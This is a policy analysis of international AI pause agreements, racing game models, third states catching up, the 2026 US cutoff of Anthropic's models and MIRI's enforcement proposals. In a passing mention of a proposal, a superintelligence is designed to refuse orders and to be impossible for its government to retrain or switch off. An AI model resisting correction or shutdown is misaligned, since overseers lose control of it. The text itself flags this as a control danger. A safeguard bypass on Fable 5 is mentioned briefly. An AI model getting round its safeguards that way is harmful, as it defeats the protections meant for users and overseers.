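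An agreement between closer rivals is harder to keep. Gan considers a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and advances only through its own research. It would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could begin at the baseline cost. Halving the cost would allow one, but Gan's formula implies that it would last only about five months. A Chinese programme that closed the compute gap would therefore make a later agreement much harder to reach, even if its models stayed as far behind.

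### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The figure also applies to a particular future, since his capability scale runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The payoffs are the weakest part, because Gan states that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. The result is also sensitive to the risks. When he replaces the chosen risks with those from his own simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a cheat, so its threat to restart is not credible. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the countries gain so little from cooperation that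 the agreement lasts about three days. A moderate level of danger therefore supports a longer agreement than a very high or a low one.

The model also sets a low standard for deterrence. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring would catch a cheat within the window only 32% of the time. That is enough to deter cheating in the model because governments care only about the average outcome. A real government would probably want better odds before it stopped its own programme, but the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, at the baseline cost, gives them just under a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time.

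Gan also treats a temporary lead as decisive. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. The follower passes the frozen frontier, then slows down because it has nobody to copy. The leader restarts on schedule, overtakes it and still reaches the top of the capability scale first. The cheating is a disaster only if the follower can use a lead of about two years to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's programme. That is plausible for AI that can automate research and cyberattacks, but it is an assumption of the model.

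Other simplifications could move the date either way. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, but false alarms would make a real agreement more fragile. He also fixes the window for a cheating leader at 12 months, and if it shrank as compute grew, the agreement could end at month 12.4. In the other direction, he models one round of decisions at a time, but governments that expect to renew an agreement many times have more reason to keep it.

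The general mechanism is more reliable than the dates. If compute grows during a pause, a secret programme needs less time the later it starts, however governments value the outcomes. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a pause of about five years, would need cheap monitoring, a limit on new chips or a detection standard that tightens each year.

### A third state two years behind

Gan's model has only two countries, but the constant-speed formula can be applied to a third. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from his paper. Suppose the United States and China halt, and a state two years behind them stays out of the pause. It has been keeping pace with them, and four-fifths of its progress comes from diffusion, so u = 4 again. Its catch-up time is about twice its lag, so it reaches the frozen frontier in about four years.

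Changing one or two assumptions at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption about the third state | Months to reach the frozen frontier |
|---|---|
| Four-fifths of its progress is diffusion, and its own research stays constant | 48 |
| Half of its progress is diffusion | 33 |
| Its research capacity doubles every year | 27 |
| It can build on an open-weight model four months behind the frontier | 15 |
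| Diffusion stops at the halt | 120 |
| Diffusion stops, and its research capacity doubles every year | 36 |

Buying chips is the most obvious way to shorten the wait. If the state's research capacity doubled every year, as Gan assumes for his follower, it would catch up in a little over two years. Renting foreign compute or hiring researchers from the halted laboratories would have a similar effect. Theft, which the equation leaves out, would be quicker than any of these, because a stolen copy of a frontier model closes the whole gap at once.

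The 15-month figure is probably too short, because it assumes that a state that downloads a model understands how to improve it as well as its developer does. The state gets the published parameters without the training data, the lessons of failed experiments or the developer's staff. Still, an open-weight model gives an outsider a starting point, a teacher model for distillation that nobody can switch off, and an assistant for its own research. Parties that wanted a long pause would therefore have good reason to stop publishing such models well before it began.

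If they also ended all other diffusion, the state would need ten years with constant research capacity, but only three if it kept doubling that capacity. Preventing copying therefore has to be combined with limits on chips, and each is much less effective without the other.

Monitoring does not deter a state outside the agreement. That state can develop AI openly, and the parties must then stop it, persuade it to join, or resume development before it overtakes them. In Gan's baseline, distrust between the two parties ends their agreement at month 18.9. The third state catches up later than that in every case except the one with the open-weight model. If monitoring cost half as much, the parties could trust each other until month 31.8, but by then an outsider whose research capacity doubled every year would already have passed the frontier at which they paused.

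## What additional competitors do to safety in a race

An outsider that catches up during a pause becomes one more competitor if the race resumes. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of how much care competitors take in such a race. In most of them, an extra competitor makes a disaster more likely, but the size of the increase depends on how close the newcomer is to the leader, how hostile it is and what the others know about it.

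### Two teams and five teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. The team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

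A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. A team that drops all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in skill at µ = 1, but only a fifth of that difference at µ = 5.

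Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

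s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en

With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Adding teams doesn't change what a team gains by cutting corners, but it makes each team give less weight to the extra danger. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning gives that danger only a fifth of its full weight, because its own corner-cutting creates the danger only if it wins.

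If every team's skill is public, the most skilled team wins, and how careful it can be depends on the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety at s. To overtake it, the runner-up must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives the runner-up an expected value of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is at least e.

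The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Five teams, µ = 5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams can reduce the risk only when each team knows just its own skill. In that case the less skilled teams take the most risk, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be one of them. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8, where the risk is only about 5%. For friendlier teams, with an enmity of 0.1, that threshold falls to about 1.24, where the risk is still 26%. When everyone's skill is public, extra teams always increase the risk, because they narrow the expected gap between the best two.

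The five teams in this model are equally likely to be the best, which describes states poorly because a new national programme usually starts years behind the United States and China. Every pair of teams in the model also has the same level of enmity, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that choose how fast to develop AI. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving early but takes into account only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan assumed the 75%, taking it from the AI Futures Project, so only the differences between these figures are results of the model. In another version, he assumes that each added company brings its own fixed amount of danger. Individual companies may then slow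 down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan treats newcomers as the equals of those already racing.

### Decisive races and secret programmes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If kᵢ is a state's capability minus its safety, then

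P(i wins) = exp(m kᵢ) / [exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)]

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the leading state wins. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1 and an 88% chance when m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because neglecting safety then does more to help a state win.

Information about rivals can make a race safer if states learn that they are far apart and compete less, or more dangerous if they learn that they are close and drop their precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, a race in which capabilities are public is safer than a secret one when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher. They expect m to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942, the American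 government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and the work had become secret and hurried.

Mistakes about a rival can also start a race. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the government built missiles faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Rivals could easily make the same mistake about new AI programmes, since governments announce far more compute than they have.

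Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. The model also includes only two states, and neither can choose to stay out of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons.

In one extension of the model, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This matters more as the number of states grows. Even without that effect, the overall risk rises with each additional system. If each state's system independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19% with two systems and 41% with five.

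### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands well. In one example, each attempt with the most powerful version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% for a version one level below.

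A laggard takes large safety risks when losing would be very bad for it and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can deploy the same capability at a risk of 1% instead of 11%. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. A newcomer to a bitter rivalry could therefore be harmless at first, then reckless, then somewhat more careful as it caught up.

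Stafford and colleagues also worked through numerical examples with three states. One leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the laggards have little chance of winning, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity and the laggards' chances are both high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest, which is roughly the present position of the United States, China and any third state. They nevertheless suspect that extra competitors would add danger where secrets are hard to keep. Two evenly matched rivals may each wait in the hope of winning with a safe version, and that hope fades as more rivals join.

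Helping a laggard with safety can backfire, because a modest improvement can lead it to deploy technology it would not otherwise have deployed. In an example with low enmity, the laggard holds back if its best technology carries a risk between 17% and 20%. Below 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they can build.

The model assumes that states learn at the same fixed rate, however much they spend and whatever their rivals publish. A real follower learns faster when there is more to copy, so the gap that determines its behaviour depends partly on the leader. The model also assumes that both governments know the odds and agree that a disaster is worse than losing, though a real laggard might dispute that ranking.

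Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors who fall behind take more risks with safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this pattern in a short, stylised race. But the finding came from exploratory analysis, and the risk fell only on the player who took it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause out of self-interest. In their model, two states choose once between pausing and racing, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose there is little technological uncertainty, the winner takes everything, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The paper's formulas then imply that the leader will pause alone if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory is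 good. The laggard keeps racing until its own ratio reaches about 3.6, so if both governments' ratios lie between those values, only the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause, but have not modelled this.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

The usual argument for racing is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States must get there before China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that the advantage would be decisive, but argue that this makes racing self-defeating for three reasons.

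Nuclear-armed rivals would see the leader's project as a threat to their survival and would have reason to attack it or steal from it. They might hold off if they thought they could win the race, but then it would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. An AI that could defeat every army and every other AI system would probably have improved very quickly, and people would find it hardest to control during that rapid improvement. Whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

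Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the others also hold back. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does worse by racing when the other holds back, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma.

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if p is at least 1/9 (about 11%). Imperfect verification could give a state that much confidence that its rival will hold back.

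More states make restraint harder, although Katzke and Futerman don't calculate by how much. Suppose that one racing state is enough to ruin restraint for the rest, and that each state decides independently. With five states, each needs to be 58% confident that each of the other four will show restraint. With ten, each needs to be 78% confident. These figures overstate the problem if some of the states are too far behind to matter.

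Supporters of an American lead doubt that competitors can trust each other at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, as quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. The same year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", though he has since called for a slower pace. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues cite, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive announced plans for superintelligence soon after a public call to prohibit it. It argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

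The race models give this side some support, since a leader far enough ahead can take full precautions without losing the race. An example in Katzke and Futerman's own paper does too. If building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and holding back carries a 20% chance that China builds it first, a government that considers the two outcomes equally bad will choose to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. The case against racing therefore depends on whether the other states can credibly promise to stop.

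It also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even human-level AI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, states have less reason to race and less reason to attack a leader. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that a government may attack because it believes, even wrongly, that its rival is about to gain such an advantage.

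In the same volume, Sarah Kreps thinks a fast, open race could be more stable than a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, while Miles Brundage thinks speed itself makes companies and governments cut corners. The race models fit Brundage's argument about competitive pressure better. They support Kreps on openness, but only if winning is not too decisive.

### The case for more states at the frontier

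Fearon's argument suggests how more competitors could reduce danger. If several states are near the frontier, none is likely to dominate the others, so losing the race does less harm to each of them. In the models, this means lower enmity (e), which measures how much a state minds a rival's success.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams when no team knows anyone's skill. Going from two teams to five would then leave the risk unchanged if enmity fell to 40% of its old level. In the other two cases, starting from µ = 1 and e = 1, enmity would have to fall to between 38% and 49%. The arrival of new competitors would therefore have to make losing less than half as bad as before. That is plausible for a nuclear power that expects to stay a few months behind, but unlikely for a state that expects the winner to be able to disarm it.

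The AI Futures Project wants other countries to catch up for a related reason. In interview extracts from Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI "terrible" because it would let a few company heads or one president control armies of superhuman workers. By the mid-2030s in Plan A, companies in several countries have reached the level at which development pauses, and they sell broadly equivalent products.

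Plan A tries to remove the usual danger of extra competitors by supervising them. Each government keeps to the shared limit and can see and object to the others' research. A company gains little by cutting corners if it can't get ahead. Gan's model of racing companies supports this in an idealised case where every company publishes its findings immediately. The companies then no longer compete, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Delayed publication or private research restores some of the competition.

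The leader gives up the most under this arrangement. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at the evaluation group METR and admires the plan, says that the United States would give up a "huge chunk" of its lead and that companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets. If the deal collapsed after others had caught up, the race would resume among several closely matched states that knew one another's abilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is one of the most dangerous situations when enmity is high. Rivals would keep what they had learned even if the newer data centres were destroyed, as Plan A envisages.

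### Far behind, close behind or allied to a leader

The public-information formula shows how much one newcomer can matter. Suppose the leader is 0.5 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1). The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. Adding a third state 0.8 behind the leader changes nothing, because the closer rival still limits the leader's safety level. Adding an equally hostile state only 0.2 behind the leader lowers that safety level to 0.2 and raises the risk to 80%.

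If the third state is just as close but friendly, with an enmity of 0.2, the risk stays at 50%. Such a state would rather see the leader succeed than gamble to overtake it. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks in developing the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

A newcomer far behind the leaders has little effect on a race already under way, as long as the leaders know how far behind it is. It matters more during a pause, when it has time to catch up. A hostile newcomer close behind the leaders is dangerous during both a race and a pause.

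A client state depends on a leading state for chips or protection, so it is better counted as part of its patron than as a separate competitor. Its data centres widen the gap between the leading states if its patron is ahead and narrow it if its patron is behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap lets the leader be more careful, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, it may provoke a capable runner-up to gamble. Stafford and colleagues warn middle powers against trying to adjust the gap as a general policy, and think reducing enmity may work better.

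A patron can also give a client a reason not to compete. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. When the prize for leading is high, though, it works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The shared discoveries also make the client more capable, so if it later broke with its patron, it would enter the race closer to the front than it would have without the help.

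## Why a third state would join, stay out or side with a great power

A client state gains from a bargain with its patron only while the patron keeps supplying what it promised. In June 2026 the United States cut off every other country, including its closest allies, from two of its best AI models, and governments that had expected to buy American AI indefinitely had to reconsider. A middle power can ally itself with a leading state, trade its help for guarantees, buy from several suppliers, stay neutral, build its own models or join an agreement that restrains everyone.

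### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, meant for general use. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, a US order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order contained no details of the security concern. Officials had described a way around Fable 5's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same, and applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. A senior White House official, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on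 Anthropic*, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. The terms he describes don't guarantee access for foreign customers. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so other companies' customers had reason to worry too.

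*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected strong reactions from European politicians within days of the shutdown. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

Governments mostly responded by asking for access. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reports that the UK and the EU lobbied for exemptions, and that EU and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme but Washington did not commit to it. The EU had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access alone. In July the European Commission published a plan that included arrangements for secure access to advanced AI, according to the German Marshall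 Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that India's government began a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control.

There is less evidence that the shutdown produced new money. The EU's largest relevant plan aims for €422 billion of investment in chips, cloud computing and AI over a decade, but it came out nine days before the order, and the Commission had not settled how to finance it. At the end of July the Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the public commitment had shrunk from the €20 billion ambition of February 2025.

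A cut-off encourages home-grown programmes, but the effect may be modest if users can switch to another supplier. Suppose a hospital system values an American model at 100 a year and a weaker domestic one at 80, and that losing the American model without warning would cost it 300. It should choose the domestic model if it thinks the chance of a cut-off in a given year is above about 7%. If it could switch to another supplier and lose only 50, the chance would have to be above 40%.

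Most European users were in the second position. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) judged the short-term damage limited, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 and remained on sale. Chinese developers also gained an opportunity. Axios reported that while Fable 5 was unavailable, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was the highest-ranked model still available in one web development ranking.

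The shutdown therefore pushed foreign customers towards Chinese models at least as much as towards models from their own countries. That is a problem for a government that wants to export American AI and for anyone who wants the leaders to be cautious. A foreign government cannot easily tell whether a leader is withholding a model for safety or to keep an advantage, and either way it has the same reason to look for a substitute. A negotiated halt would give it less reason to look for one if people everywhere kept the models they already had.

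### Six choices for a middle power

Siding with a leader is probably the quickest way to get advanced AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) says the UAE did this from a position of strength, trading capital and energy for American chips and models. An ally avoids most of the cost of developing the technology, and can ask for written terms on when its patron may suspend access. Without such terms, an alliance gave no protection from the June order, which treated allies and rivals alike.

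*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager" and is much more pessimistic about it. For the wager to succeed, the patron must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid an extremely destructive war with its rivals. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the wager would succeed about a third of the time. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron violated its sovereignty. This pessimism depends on superintelligence being decisive. If AI progress levels off before that point, allying with a leader looks more like buying foreign fighter jets, which many states do without losing their independence.

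Forethought, a research nonprofit, proposes a harder bargain for democracies with some influence over AI, such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would help the United States stay ahead of China and host American data centres, and in return get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and equipment to China. They would also ask for kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

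Forethought argues that AI has to be combined with factories, skilled workers and local knowledge, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain could go to their foreign customers. Developers also need countries to host their data centres. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from its competitor xAI for $1.25 billion a month, so a country with spare power and buildings has something to offer.

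A supplier's threat to turn to China is harder to believe, because Washington can block many sales to China. Several suppliers acting together would be more credible. But carrying out the threat would narrow the gap between the two leading states, and in most of the race models a narrower gap leaves the one ahead less room for caution.

As a last protection, Forethought wants superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack or subjugate other countries. It concedes that this would be truly binding only if the United States could not retrain, replace or switch off the system. People who fear losing control of AI would consider that a greater danger than the one it is meant to prevent.

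Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", which means keeping control of the parts of AI where dependence would hurt most, buying the rest and staying able to change supplier. It sees the best opportunity in robotics and industrial AI for hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers may reject a Chinese system at any price. Governments could be the first customers. The whole effort would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, but Brookings thinks existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions.

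Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and industry in this way. Its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips leaves it exposed to American export controls. If each chip is equivalent to four H100s, roughly the average for Nvidia's 2026 output, the cluster could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three weeks. A country can therefore acquire enough hardware to reach the frontier during a pause, even if it never intended to compete there.

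Whether a state can stay neutral depends mostly on how the leading AI powers compete. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) describes three cases. In the first, both leaders treat AI as something to sell, like oil, and a middle power with a decent income can buy from both. In the second, both treat AI as a weapon, and a middle power has to choose a patron and prove that it can keep secrets. In the third, the United States restricts its models while China spreads cheap ones, and a neutral state risks finding out too late that it needed the restricted models.

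Events in 2026 look most like Leicht's third case. In August Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter telling 35 countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The draft says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", as quoted in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. The apparent target was an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July. Kazakhstan had joined both that organisation and Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings notes that the wording could also cover projects that middle powers set up among themselves.

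Neutrality has some advantages for as long as a state can maintain it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with a great power on selected issues and broker compromises between rival sets of rules. Such states could help broker a restraint agreement, a role that would be difficult for a state that has already chosen a side.

Building frontier models at home best protects a state against a cut-off, but it may be a poor use of money. Meta is investing $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and AI Frontiers says Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, thinks Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models. She doubts closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. Her argument is strong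 for ordinary business uses but weaker for cyber defence, where an attacker with a slightly better model may find a flaw the defender missed.

Joining a restraint agreement addresses the danger that one of the leaders becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else, while staying out or siding with a great power does not. A state with no realistic chance of winning the race gives up little by promising not to compete. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, calls middle powers the "next best hope" for AI safety because neither leader will take the responsibility. Some proposals have middle powers start a treaty themselves. But a halt by the leaders protects outsiders as well as members, so a state can stay out, enjoy that protection and sell its services to anyone who wants to escape the rules.

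### How outsiders weaken an agreement

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, has worked through what such outsiders could do and how members could respond:

| What an outsider does | How it weakens the agreement | MIRI's proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts research that members have banned at home | Members suspect one another of cheating | Make it illegal for members' citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip such research anywhere |
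| Hires researchers from halted laboratories | A few people can bring much of the expertise | Fund safer jobs for them, discourage travel to outsiders and threaten arrest |
| Sells AI without the cost of complying | Members' companies lose sales and lobby against the agreement | Ban imports of those services |
| Improves chips and algorithms | Smaller clusters become dangerous | Deny it chips and chipmaking equipment, and lower the thresholds |
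| Stays out and does none of this | Members still have to pay to monitor it | Have wealthier members bear most of the early cost |

Small countries have a particular reason to wait before joining. Monitoring is expensive relative to their economies, and most expensive at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members. If the United States and China paid for most of it, small countries could join later at little cost.

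Import bans would work best against companies that need foreign customers. They could also hurt members, whose hospitals and businesses would lose access to better products. People who think a halt is a mistake might welcome this pressure on members to relax rules that had become too strict.

The main inducement MIRI proposes is supervised access to the members' data centres for uses such as medicine. Scher and colleagues add security benefits. The June shutdown made such offers less convincing, because a government that has lost access once will ask what prevents it from happening again. An agreement that included both the United States and China could offer more assurance than either country could alone, since a state cut off by one might still get compute from the other. Placing some of the supervised chips on the new member's territory would reassure it further, though the chips would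 also be easier to seize there.

Under the draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary*, penalties start with trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. If an outsider continued towards superintelligence, members could disrupt its computers and then seize or disable its hardware. The treaty also recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations as a last resort. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large computing clusters, and would face the same measures if it then pursued superintelligence.

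MIRI cites as precedents the crippling sanctions most of the world imposed on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme by other states. These cases show that states will make sacrifices to stop the spread of a dangerous technology, but North Korea got its weapons anyway. The nuclear order survived that failure, but by MIRI's reasoning a halt to frontier AI development might not survive a similar one, because a single misaligned superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

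A small calculation shows when inducements and penalties should be enough. Suppose membership is worth B to a government, and the penalties for staying out would cost it L. It values success in its own project at V, and thinks the members would stop the project with probability q. Leaving aside the cost of the project, joining is at least as good when

B + L ≥ (1 − q)V

If B and L are both 2 and V is 10, the government will join if it thinks the chance of being stopped is at least 60%. Doubling the inducement and the penalty lowers that threshold to 20%. But if the government values success at 100, because it expects superintelligence to make it dominant, the threshold is 92% even with the doubled measures. Trade measures can persuade a state that wants income or prestige, but a state that expects to dominate the world will join only if it believes its project would fail. A government that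 shared MIRI's fears would give V a negative value and have no reason to start a project.

### A Gulf state, India and Russia

The UAE would probably join an agreement that the United States supported. It already belongs to Pax Silica, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* records that it signed the June statement on AI opportunities. It has no frontier laboratory, so it would gain little by staying out except rent from developers that wanted to escape the rules. Members could match that rent by hosting supervised compute on its campus, and they could refuse to replace its chips as they wore out.

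The members would need to bring in the UAE before a halt began, because a laboratory could otherwise move to Abu Dhabi and use the chips already there. They would also have to compensate the UAE for lost growth, since a halt could reduce demand for the parts of its campus that it has not yet built. If the United States stayed out, the UAE would have little reason to join and a good deal to lose by offending the US government.

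India is more independent and would ask for more. It belongs to Pax Silica, but it is also Leicht's example of a state that keeps up relations with both great powers. After the June order, some Indians proposed a national AI fund of $5 billion a year, while others preferred to build on open models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*).

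A halt would make that fund far more useful. Five billion dollars is a tenth of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, so India could not keep up while the frontier was advancing. But it would buy most of a leading cluster at the price Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2026. If the frontier stopped advancing and India could still buy chips, a few years of funding could plausibly let it catch up. An agreement that ignored India would therefore increase the return on an Indian programme.

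Members could put economic pressure on India, whose large technology companies sell services around the world and increasingly use American AI to provide them. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, plans to give Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. If members banned imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, they could badly hurt such companies. Military threats would be reckless because India has nuclear weapons.

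India has long refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as discriminatory because it lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. A halt that left the best AI models in American and Chinese hands would invite the same complaint. In the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would initially form the governing executive council, which could admit other states with significant power. A council seat and guaranteed compute would probably do more than sanctions to persuade India to join.

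Russia is the hardest of the three to coerce. Western governments have sanctioned it heavily since 2022, so they have few economic penalties left to threaten, and its nuclear arsenal makes a raid on a Russian data centre almost too dangerous to consider. A laboratory that moved there would be safe from most of MIRI's later measures, and its researchers would risk arrest only when they travelled abroad. Members could still attempt cyber sabotage, but Russia might retaliate.

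Russia lacks compute. With 10,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months, not counting the experiments before it. Those chips would amount to about 1.5% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. Keeping Russia below that level would require much tighter controls than today's, and China would have to enforce them, since it makes its own chips and trades heavily with Russia. A member of the agreement could also supply the chips itself and run a secret project in Russia. The other members might detect the project but could not shut it down by force.

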